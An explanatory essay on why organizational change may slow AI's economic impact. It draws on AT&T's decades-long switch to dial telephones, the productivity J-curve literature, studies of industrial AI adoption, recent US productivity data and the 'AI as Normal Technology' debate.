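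AT&T had most of what firms usually lack when they fail to adopt a technology. It was enormous, could raise money easily, had skilled managers and engineers, and made its own equipment. It also knew early on about the automatic telephone switch, which Almon Strowger invented in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

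Before dial telephones, a customer picked up the receiver and told an operator whom to call. A light on the switchboard showed that someone was waiting. The first operator took the request and usually passed it to a second, who rang the other telephone and plugged in a wire to connect the call. At busy times, the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. In the 1920 census, 65 percent of telephone workers with a known occupation were operators, and most of them were young women.

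AT&T had designed almost everything else on the assumption that an operator would be there.

| Part of the business | With operators | With dial telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers | Callers spoke the name of an exchange and four digits | Callers dialed letters and digits |
| Customers' equipment | Telephones had no dial | Customers needed new telephones and new directories |
| Billing | The operator timed the call and wrote a ticket | Other workers took over these records |
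| Information and emergency calls | The operator who answered could help or find someone who could | Exchanges needed a separate way to handle them |
| Costs | Wages rose with the number of calls | More of the cost was equipment that AT&T bought in advance |

Telephone numbers were especially awkward because a caller could ask an operator for "Main 2345", but a rotary dial sent only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits, so that the caller could dial M, A and I, which the machine received as 6, 2 and 4, followed by 2345. Customers then had to learn to dial, and the telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, cinema announcements and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's job, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to do it for them.

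The exchanges needed new wiring, sometimes new buildings, and people to maintain the machines. They also needed enough operators to stay until the day of the change, although those operators knew their jobs were about to end. Regulators had to approve any new prices. Newspapers reported the job losses in one city after another, and Congress eventually held hearings. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years after the change, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

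Feigenbaum and Gross used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and a company list to date the arrival of dial service in 688 cities by April 1940. For cities of up to 100,000 people, they then compared census records of telephone workers before and after the change, using cities without dial service as the comparison group. The number of operators fell by a third to a half. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls. Those who stayed were older on average, which suggests that dial service had replaced the simpler work.

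Among other jobs, the number of clerks rose by about 10 percent, electrical engineers by 14 percent and managers by 9 percent, though from small starting numbers. The number of electricians fell by about 10 percent. Each manager supervised about 13 fewer workers; the average across the sample was 22 workers per manager. These other jobs would have changed little if the machine had only replaced the operators.

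### When half-automation raises costs

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how one task can hold up a whole firm. They call a task that enters every activity of the business an integral task, and connecting calls comes close to that at AT&T. Take the integral task together with one activity that depends on it, such as billing. The cost of that activity is

g = 1 − ½α(s + t) − β·m.

Here s is 1 if a machine does the integral task and 0 if people do it, and t is defined the same way for billing. Automating either task saves ½α. In the last term, m is 1 if machines do both tasks or people do both, and 0 if the firm mixes them, so β is the saving from using the same method for both.

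Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With people doing both tasks, the cost is 0.85. If AT&T automates only the switching, it saves 0.10 but loses the matching bonus of 0.15, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. Automating the switching alone would therefore be a mistake even if the machines were free. Feigenbaum and Gross prove that this holds whenever β is greater than half of α.

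Complete automation avoids the mismatch but requires more investment. A firm with 10 activities would have to pay for 11 automation projects, one for each activity and one for the integral task, and the savings might not cover the cost. In the model, such a firm waits until its market grows or the machines become better or cheaper, then changes everything at once.

The model shows that the mechanism is possible, but it assumes a value for matching instead of measuring one. AT&T's network also combined manual and automatic exchanges for almost sixty years. Engineers built switchboards that let the two pass calls to each other, so the company could convert one town while the next still had operators. A firm that can build good connections between its old and new parts doesn't have to change everything at once.

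### Where the ninety years went

Almost ninety years passed between Strowger's invention and the last conversion, but only some of them are evidence that reorganizing is slow.

For much of the first thirty years, automatic switches weren't good enough. AT&T's early tests found that they produced no real savings and no better service than operators. The company tested them almost continuously from 1907, but they took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T began to recommend them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The first installation followed in 1919.

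This makes it hard to say how much of the thirty years was due to the organization. Some of the engineering was needed only because the switches had to work with the rest of AT&T's network, so the same work both improved the machines and fitted them to the business. A few independent telephone companies had adopted Strowger's switch much earlier, mainly in small rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard day and night. This suggests that the switch was already useful where a company had less to rearrange, although these companies also had more to gain from a machine that worked at night.

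AT&T adopted dial service fairly quickly at first. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, even though the Depression stopped most new projects for a time. Government restrictions on copper during the Second World War interrupted the work again. Large cities generally got dial service first. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

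Much of this order arose because the number of possible connections in a telephone network grows roughly with the square of the number of customers. Q customers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 100 telephones has 4,950 and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. Operators in a large city had to learn more exchange names, reach more of the switchboard and pass more calls to each other. AT&T also worried that it would run out of suitable women to hire. Operating the switchboard was therefore both a bottleneck and the hardest task to change.

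Operators coped well in small towns, so AT&T had little reason to hurry there. The island of Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when AT&T converted its exchange. The last forty years of the conversion are therefore mostly evidence that small exchanges had little to gain from it. Farmers similarly kept their horses until tractors became worth buying.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have slowed it down. Regulators limited its profits to a set return on its capital, which gave it less reason to cut costs. But the limit also gave it a reason to buy equipment, because more capital justified higher prices, and newspapers often reported a price increase when dial service arrived. The change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, so American regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones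 in both countries, so we can't tell from these three cases how competition would have affected the pace. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that it would have slowed automation further by dividing the market among companies too small to justify the investment.

### Using AI for one task or for the whole system

Some technologies spread quickly because people can adopt them without changing much else, as farmers did with hybrid corn and doctors did with antibiotics. A shop could use barcode scanners at the checkout, but to get the full benefit it also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packages.

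The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish two ways of using AI. A point solution fits into an existing task, as when a bank uses AI to flag suspicious card payments. A system solution requires redesigning the whole work process. Their example is a shop that predicts its customers' wishes well enough to send goods before anyone orders them. The shop would have to collect unwanted goods as cheaply as it delivers them, and rethink its warehouses and payments.

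Even a point solution can disturb the work around it, because better predictions lead a firm to vary its decisions more. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models this effect, treating AI as a tool for prediction. Suppose an insurer that paid a flat $400 for every cracked windscreen now uses AI to predict the cost of each repair, and pays between $250 and $900. Each payment is more accurate, but the call center can no longer tell customers what to expect, and repair shops can't plan around a standard price.

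The insurer could deal with this by separating its departments more, for example by telling the call center never to quote an amount. Agrawal and colleagues find that this separation, which they call modularity, makes AI easier to adopt but gives up the gains from departments working closely together. If a firm can coordinate its decisions well, the result can reverse, making AI more attractive in a firm whose parts depend on each other. For the insurer, a system that shared each prediction with the call center, the repair shops and the finance team at once might make the variation useful.

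Premise 4, that AI must wait for firms to reorganize, depends mainly on how many tasks resemble connecting telephone calls. Deciding insurance claims seems to be one such task, because it affects what customers send in, what repair shops charge, how much money the insurer sets aside and how junior adjusters learn the business.

But AT&T needed new numbers, telephones, directories and habits largely because its machines couldn't recognize speech. A present-day AI system could have answered the call and recognized the name of the exchange. A machine that reads the same letters and talks to the same repair shops as an adjuster should likewise need fewer changes around it, which means a lower β in the model of Feigenbaum and Gross. Automating one task at a time can then be profitable.

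Many of the technical complements are also in place. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists investments in data, computing power and the cloud, and notes that for many users generative AI is just a new app or a new feature in an old one. These conditions remove some obstacles to adoption. They help less when an insurer wants AI to set the rules for paying claims, because the insurer would still have to decide who is accountable for a wrongful refusal and where its future managers will come from.

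### What happens when firms can copy the whole set

Complementarity can also make change sudden. An owner who sees a rival earning 130 no longer has to search for a combination that works, and has good reason to make all the changes, because making only some of them leaves profit at 90 or 95. So an industry might change little for years and then reorganize quickly once one firm has found such a combination.

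AT&T's conversions to dial service followed this pattern in each town. The company learned from its early conversions and developed a standard procedure for later ones. It installed the equipment, handed out telephones and directories, taught people to dial, hired temporary operators, and then connected the wires. In most of the smaller cities, everyone switched at once.

This weakens premise 3, which holds that reorganizing is a costly investment that people make at human speed. Much of the cost comes from discovering which changes belong together, and if other firms can copy what the pioneers learn, only the pioneers have to bear that cost. Imitators still have to make the changes themselves. An insurer that copied a rival's entire claims department would need to retrain its adjusters, rewrite its contracts with repair shops and satisfy its regulator. That might take several years, but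 there is no obvious reason it should take decades.

The argument for decades of delay depends partly on how well firms can copy each other. An outsider can see that a rival has bought an AI system, but may not see its new rules for checking the system's decisions or its new training methods. A firm that copies only the visible part may get poor results and conclude that the system doesn't work. Some of the necessary changes also differ from firm to firm. If an insurer's rules for paying claims are unwritten and known only to its senior adjusters, it can't get them by copying a rival.

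AT&T had unusual advantages because it owned the local telephone firms, wrote the instructions and made the machines. Its engineers still had to persuade local managers who doubted that the switches were reliable or would save money. Firms that copy a competitor have less help. With AI, the best way to organize a firm may also change with each new generation of models, so a firm that spends three years installing a rival's design could finish after the rival has replaced it.

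## Unrecorded investment and the productivity J-curve

When a firm reorganizes, it pays some employees to rewrite procedures, clean up old records and train their colleagues. No customer buys this work, and national statistics record almost none of it as output. Productivity therefore appears to fall while the firm is building something useful, and appears to jump once the firm starts to use it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates how large these errors could be. Its model supports part of premise 3, because it treats reorganizing as a costly investment, but it doesn't establish how long the investment takes.

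### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. It assigns ten employees to redesign how everyone works, and output falls to 90. After three years, they finish the redesign and return to their old jobs. Output rises to 115, with the same number of employees and the same machines.

| | Before | Each year of the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that the statistics record | 100 | 90 | 115 |
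| New procedures, valued at their cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All output | 100 | 100 | 115 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10 percent and then rising by 28 percent, from 90 to 115. Both figures are misleading because they leave out the firm's investment in new procedures. During the redesign the firm produced as much as before, but a tenth of its output consisted of these procedures. Afterwards it used them as an extra input, which had taken 30 units of output to create. Suppose such an investment has to earn 20 percent a year to be worth making, partly because procedures go out of date. Then 6 of the extra 15 units are a return on the investment, and only 9 are a true gain in productivity.

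### The two missing terms

Official growth in total factor productivity, g_A, is what remains of output growth once economists have subtracted the contributions of recorded capital and labor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add a stock of unrecorded capital, U, and the unrecorded investment that builds it, I, which grow at the rates g_U and g_I. Let η be unrecorded investment as a share of all output, recorded or not, and let s_U be the earnings of the unrecorded stock as a share of recorded output. Measured productivity growth minus true productivity growth is then

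gap = η × (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) × s_U × g_U.

The η × (g_A − g_I) term accounts for unrecorded investment, which is output that the statistics omit. When that investment grows faster than measured productivity, the term is negative and official growth is too low. The s_U term accounts for the unrecorded stock, which is an input that the statistics also omit. Whatever the stock helps to produce is counted as productivity, which makes official growth too high.

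Suppose official productivity growth is 1 percent a year. Early on, unrecorded investment makes up 5 percent of all output and grows by 20 percent a year, which lowers measured growth by 0.95 points. The stock of capital built by this investment is still small, earning 2 percent of recorded output and growing by 15 percent a year, which raises measured growth by about 0.3 points. True growth is therefore about 1.7 percent. Years later, unrecorded investment is still 5 percent of all output but grows by only 3 percent a year, while the stock earns 10 percent of recorded output and grows by 8 percent. If official growth is again 1 percent, true growth is only about 0.3 percent.

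The J-curve shows this gap over time. The gap falls below zero while firms build unrecorded capital and rises above zero once they use it. That order doesn't follow from the algebra, but it is likely because firms must build a new kind of capital before they can use it. In slides from 2022, Syverson described the curve as a mismeasurement that "can happen" when a technology needs such investment. The gap returns to zero once the unrecorded investment, the unrecorded stock and ordinary capital all grow at the same rate.

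### Finding capital that nobody recorded

In a 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson looked for unrecorded capital in stock-market prices. If a company's shares and debt are worth $150 million but its accounts list only $100 million of assets, investors may be paying the other $50 million for know-how, trained staff and good procedures. The economists compared the market value of listed American companies with their recorded assets, using more than 260,000 yearly observations from 1962 to 2017. Investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly a dollar, and a dollar of accumulated research spending at between about $1.50 and $2.80, depending on which other factors the comparison controlled for. The economists concluded that each dollar of research capital came with roughly another dollar of unrecorded capital.

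They had no such company data for software and computers, so they assumed that each recorded dollar corresponded to $10 of market value, based on earlier research that had found about $12, with a standard error of $4. On that assumption, total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Software alone added about 12 percent and computer hardware about 3 percent, while research made almost no difference because companies had been investing in it steadily for decades.

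The 15.9 percent therefore depends partly on an assumption. With values of 5, 3 and 2 instead of 10, the gap for software was smaller but still grew over time. Share prices are also an imperfect guide to hidden capital, because they rise when a company faces little competition or when investors are too hopeful. The estimated value of research capital changed a lot from year to year, which is odd if it reflects procedures and skills that firms build slowly.

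Unrecorded investment also does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Correcting for it raises estimated growth both before and after 2004, but the increase is larger for the earlier period.

| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Corrected for unrecorded capital | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

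By these estimates, official growth was furthest below true growth in the years when official growth was fastest. Official productivity can grow quickly while firms are deep in the investment phase, so the official growth rate alone is not enough to tell which phase a country is in.

In the estimates for software, the curve began to dip in the 1990s, and in 2017 official productivity was still falling further behind the corrected level because firms kept spending more on software. This long dip doesn't imply that firms wait decades for the benefits. A firm that finishes one redesign and starts a larger one can stay in the investment phase for 25 years while benefiting from the first redesign from year four.

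Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make only a rough calculation for AI in 2017. Companies had spent about $26 billion to $39 billion on AI in 2016. Output growth fell $107 billion short of its earlier pace. To explain that whole shortfall, each dollar spent on AI would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment. They thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

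### American factories that adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and two colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, looked for the dip in individual businesses in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). With the US Census Bureau, they asked manufacturers about technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and about the use of AI in tasks such as forecasting sales or planning maintenance. The answers describe 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were common. The 2021 survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8 percent used any AI, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The four economists also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

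They estimated the effect of AI in three ways. Each figure in the table is the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, a common measure of a sizable difference between businesses.

| Comparison | Businesses it describes | Difference in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, after allowing for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | Surveyed plants in general | −1.33% |
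| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Firms in both years' data | about −2% |
| Plants that used more AI because their managers saw no lack of AI expertise | About 3% of surveyed plants | about −44% |

The 44 percent comes from trying to imitate an experiment. Businesses choose whether to use AI, so users may differ from non-users in ways that surveys don't record. The economists therefore looked for a factor that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity. They used whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers didn't name this barrier used more AI and were less productive, and the method attributes the whole difference in productivity to the AI.

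That step is risky because managers who see no lack of expertise may be poor judges of their own plants. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which managers' answers made no difference to AI use: workshops that make one-off orders, and firms with only one plant. In both groups, the answers had no clear connection with productivity either, which supports the method but doesn't prove that it works. The plants behind the 44 percent figure were also badly placed to use AI. They were 60 percent less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalized, and 48 percent less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. Even so, their estimated loss in profit was about $11 million per plant, roughly the whole profit of an average one. An abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. The December 2025 version more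 cautiously treats this estimate as one piece of evidence among several. The losses of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to what an ordinary factory experienced.

At least part of the loss was real. Plants that used more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce. The changes in these factories seem to have disrupted production, so some output was never made, whereas the ten employees in the redesign example produce something valuable that the statistics miss.

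We can't tell from the study how long the dip lasts, because the economists didn't know when each business adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. They found that firms using AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. The economists assume that hardly any of these firms used AI in 2012. If that is right, the faster growth came within nine years of adoption. But faster growth doesn't mean that a firm has made up its earlier loss, and the comparison leaves out firms that closed before 2021.

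Younger plants did best, and among them heavier AI use was associated with about 2 percent faster growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Losses were smaller at firms expanding into new markets or products, and at plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, which have plenty of similar data to learn from. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. The economists trace about half of that loss to management routines the plants abandoned after adopting AI, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. This resembles the case of a factory owner whose new machines clash with the old organization.

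Some of the benefit may also have gone to other plants. Plants without AI had about 40 percent higher output per worker if their firm used AI elsewhere. This estimate relies on a method similar to the one behind the 44 percent loss and should be read with the same caution, but it suggests that a firm as a whole can lose less than the plant where it installs the AI.

These results partly support premise 4, since existing factories had to change a good deal before AI helped them. But the systems studied made predictions for a production line, and the surveys had no question about whether people or machines made the decisions. A current AI agent that can read a plant's manuals and write to its suppliers might disrupt the work around it less, or it might disrupt more of that work by taking on more tasks.

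### Five countries

If every country that adopts a new technology goes through a J-curve, Europe and Japan should have had one when they adopted software. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, tested this with data on listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They estimated the market value of software from the data instead of assuming a figure of 10, and added organizational capital, which they built up from part of companies' selling and administrative costs.

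Only the United States had a large gap between official and corrected productivity growth. In 2019, its official total factor productivity growth was 1.6 percentage points too low, mostly because of software. The error from software stayed below 0.4 points in most years in Germany and the United Kingdom, and there was no detectable error in France or Japan. The effect of organizational capital in the United Kingdom came closest to a full J-curve, lowering measured growth by as much as 0.8 points and then raising it after 2018.

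The software figures are rough. The researchers didn't know how much software each company owned, so they estimated it by multiplying the company's total assets by the average software share in its industry. When a country's estimate was statistically weak or implausibly low, they replaced it with the average for all five countries. Differences between the countries are therefore less certain than they appear in the charts.

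Bounfour and colleagues think that European and Japanese firms bought software developed in America and avoided expensive changes to their own organizations. If so, a country can adopt a technology widely without a dip in measured productivity, because its firms never made the investment that causes one. A flat line would then be a worse sign than a dip for later productivity growth. In the United States, the gap was still wide when the data ended, so the researchers didn't observe the upturn that the theory predicts there.

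### Did the harvest begin in 2025?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase". He based this on an estimate that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, described the data behind it. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated that the economy was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, which together implied more output per worker.

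The revision to jobs explains little of the increase. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so lowering the count by 403,000 raises output per worker by only a quarter of a percent. Most of the 2.7 percent depends on the output figures, and the fourth-quarter figure was still a forecast.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, answered the optimists with a version of Solow's remark about computers, saying that AI was everywhere except in the new economic data. He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. The technology site The Decoder, in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, objected that the growth might come from companies' spending on AI data centers rather than from the use of AI. It also noted that Brynjolfsson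 had co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Brynjolfsson agreed that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

The data-center objection is stronger than it may look. The J-curve model is about total factor productivity, but the 2.7 percent figure is for labor productivity, which new equipment can raise even if no firm has reorganized.

In March the official productivity figures gave Brynjolfsson's view more support. Alex Imas's review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, updated that month, reports that the figures were revised up by a large amount. The economist Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI was affecting national productivity, changed his position. By his count, labor productivity had grown 2.8 percent over the latest year and 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, which made this the best business cycle for productivity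 growth since 1973 apart from the dot-com boom. Bounfour and colleagues cite a revised government release from the same month that puts growth at 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous cycle.

But three of those six years came before ChatGPT. Growth was about 0.6 points faster in the latest year than over the whole period, and a single year can differ by that much for many reasons. Estimates of AI's contribution vary widely. Imas cites a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI would add 0.01 points to the growth of total factor productivity in 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that generative AI might have raised labor productivity by as much as 1.1 to 1.3 percent in total since ChatGPT's release, but the calculation relied on workers' own guesses about how much time they had saved.

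Productivity growth has since been slower than in 2025. Labor productivity rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, though only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, as Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The 2.1 and 3.6 percent figures together imply an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but it hasn't clearly accelerated since Brynjolfsson's article, and one quarter's data can change that conclusion.

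The J-curve model is another reason to doubt that AI's harvest has begun. In the model, the harvest comes when unrecorded investment slows and the stock it has built up is already large. If firms were still rapidly increasing their spending on retraining staff and redesigning work around AI in 2025, official figures should have understated productivity growth that year. A harvest in 2025 would more plausibly come from older investments in software and online services, and Bounfour and colleagues do attribute the American acceleration to digitalization in the service sector. If so, the gains from reorganizing around AI would mostly still be to come.

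### How long a dip lasts

The J-curve is easy to fit to almost any productivity data. When productivity growth was weak, Brynjolfsson said that AI might be in the early part of the curve (Relihan, *A calm before the AI productivity storm*). Strong growth was explained as the later part, when earlier investment raises measured output. Both explanations may be true, but productivity figures alone could hardly have disproved either.

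The same problem arises within a single firm. Suppose a second firm also moves ten of its 100 employees to a redesign, but a bad one. Its recorded output is 90 for three years, the same as the first firm's, and returns to 100 when it abandons the redesign. Output in the second year would not show which firm would reach 115. Investors might value the better firm more highly, but they would also be guessing. Better evidence would come from following many firms that had invested different amounts, as McElheran and colleagues began to do, with the year of adoption recorded and the failed firms included.

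The equations don't determine how long the dip lasts, which is the more serious gap for the slow-handover argument. Their time subscripts could stand for months or decades. The length depends on how much unrecorded capital a firm needs and how quickly the firm can build it.

In the example, ten people spent three years on the redesign, or 30 person-years of work. With 30 people, the firm might finish in one year, but its output would fall to 70 during that year. If AI agents could do two-thirds of the work cheaply, ten people could finish in a year with output at 90. Premise 5 concerns how far AI agents can do this, for instance by making custom software much cheaper to write, which the J-curve model doesn't cover.

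Some delays may be impossible to shorten. If the firm has to wait 18 months for a regulator's approval, or needs a full year of customer complaints to know whether the new rules work, extra people and AI agents won't shorten the wait much. Anyone forecasting a handover that takes decades would need to show that such waits are long and must happen one after another, because overlapping waits add little to the total.

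Even a long dip in measured productivity wouldn't show that people were still in charge, since a firm like the insurer can hand most of its decisions to AI during the investment phase.

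## The view of AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest explanation of why the handover of firms to AI would take decades. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they follow AI from the laboratory to its effects on the economy and argue that something slows it down at every stage. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, rather than a new species that might outgrow human control. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, that automating so much of what workers do would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

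"AI as Normal Technology" presents its view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. Its median prediction is that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. It gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how likely ten years, or sixty, would be on this view. It recommends that people keep control of AI, which according to the paper requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

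### Four stages and a loop

The table applies Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages to the insurer. The limits come from slides Narayanan used to present the Knight First Amendment Institute essay to the World Bank.

| Stage | At the insurer | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: new AI methods | A laboratory trains a model that can read claims | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation: products that use the methods | A software company builds a claims system around the model | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
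| Adoption: decisions to use the products | The insurer buys the system | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can do harm |
| Diffusion: changes in firms, norms and laws | The insurer redesigns adjusters' jobs, and courts decide who is liable | Organizations and laws change slowly |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI. In support of the limit, they point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that new ideas find it harder to break through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, accepts that AI research could stall in this way but sees no sign of it yet.

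Innovation is slow partly because models are further from being products than their test scores suggest. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. The exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, but much of a lawyer's work is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do.

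Proponents of this view cite the electrification of factories as a historical example of slow diffusion. It shows that the delay can be long, but the causes of that delay are disputed. They also mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. But air traffic control has no rivals that airlines could switch to, unlike a firm such as an insurer, whose customers can leave.

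The stages also form a loop, because developers learn what is wrong with a product only when people use it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because they had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how far each round of driving could expand on the last. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines the assumptions behind both forecasts, Steve Newman gives the example of driverless Waymo taxis that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. If every improvement depends on a round of real-world use that takes years, faster research doesn't help much.

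The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more examples than a person does, which may not remain true. This is a good objection to claims about how long learning must take, but a weaker one to claims about how long it takes to find out whether a system is safe, because that depends on how often things go wrong.

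Suppose an insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, and its adjusters wrongly refuse one in 10,000 so badly that the customer sues. That makes about 20 lawsuits a year. A new AI system that halved the rate would cause about 10, but the insurer couldn't tell the difference in the first month, when it would expect one or two lawsuits at the old rate and about one at the new. It would need roughly a year, however quickly the system learns. The insurer could test the system on old claims in a day, but that wouldn't show how customers and repair shops respond to new rules. The need to wait for real outcomes might justify a delay of a year for each major change.

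### Hospitals, courts and chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence of slow adoption comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none seemed to use the kind of model behind chatbots. They infer that AI diffusion in such fields lags decades behind innovation, mainly for reasons of safety, which regulators often enforce.

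"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the danger with a tool that Epic, a supplier of hospital software, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. This is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but they were already using the tool, so in this case they were less careful than the argument requires. Some old methods may also survive because newer ones predict little better, in which case safety would explain less of the lag.

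The AI Futures Project objects that these examples involve the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

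Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that such figures combine serious and trivial uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. They added that malpractice suits, professional codes and regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

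The 76 and 12 percent figures are too far apart to treat the surveys as measuring the same thing. Even in the higher figure, the doctors still make the decision themselves, so it is evidence of fast adoption, not of handover. But if doctors came to accept whatever the chatbot suggests, a hospital could hand over part of its judgment without deciding to or reorganizing anything. The old prediction tools could hardly have spread this way.

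### Many users and few hours

In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it.

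The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20 percent of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people used each. They think generative AI may, by some measures, have spread more slowly than computers.

Hours of use are a better measure than the number of people who have ever tried a chatbot, but they can also mislead. The AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. A more serious problem for measuring handover is that the figure counts only hours in which workers use AI. It includes the time an adjuster spends drafting letters with AI but not the time an AI system spends settling claims alone overnight, so it could fall as the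 handover advances.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between giving people access to a new capability and getting them to use it. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT in 2024, but almost a year later fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically when a question required it. The low early use supports the claim that people change their habits slowly, but the later rise shows that a better product can remove the need to change them. An AI system that asked an adjuster for missing information, instead of waiting for a well-written instruction, might likewise make much of the adjuster's training unnecessary.

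### Slow to change or unwilling to let go

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI won't run firms soon, both because firms need a long time to reorganize and because people will choose to stay in control. They expect AI to do more and more of the work, while people's jobs consist increasingly of specifying what AI systems should do and checking the results. They think market forces will bring most of this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Regulation, in their view, should reinforce it.

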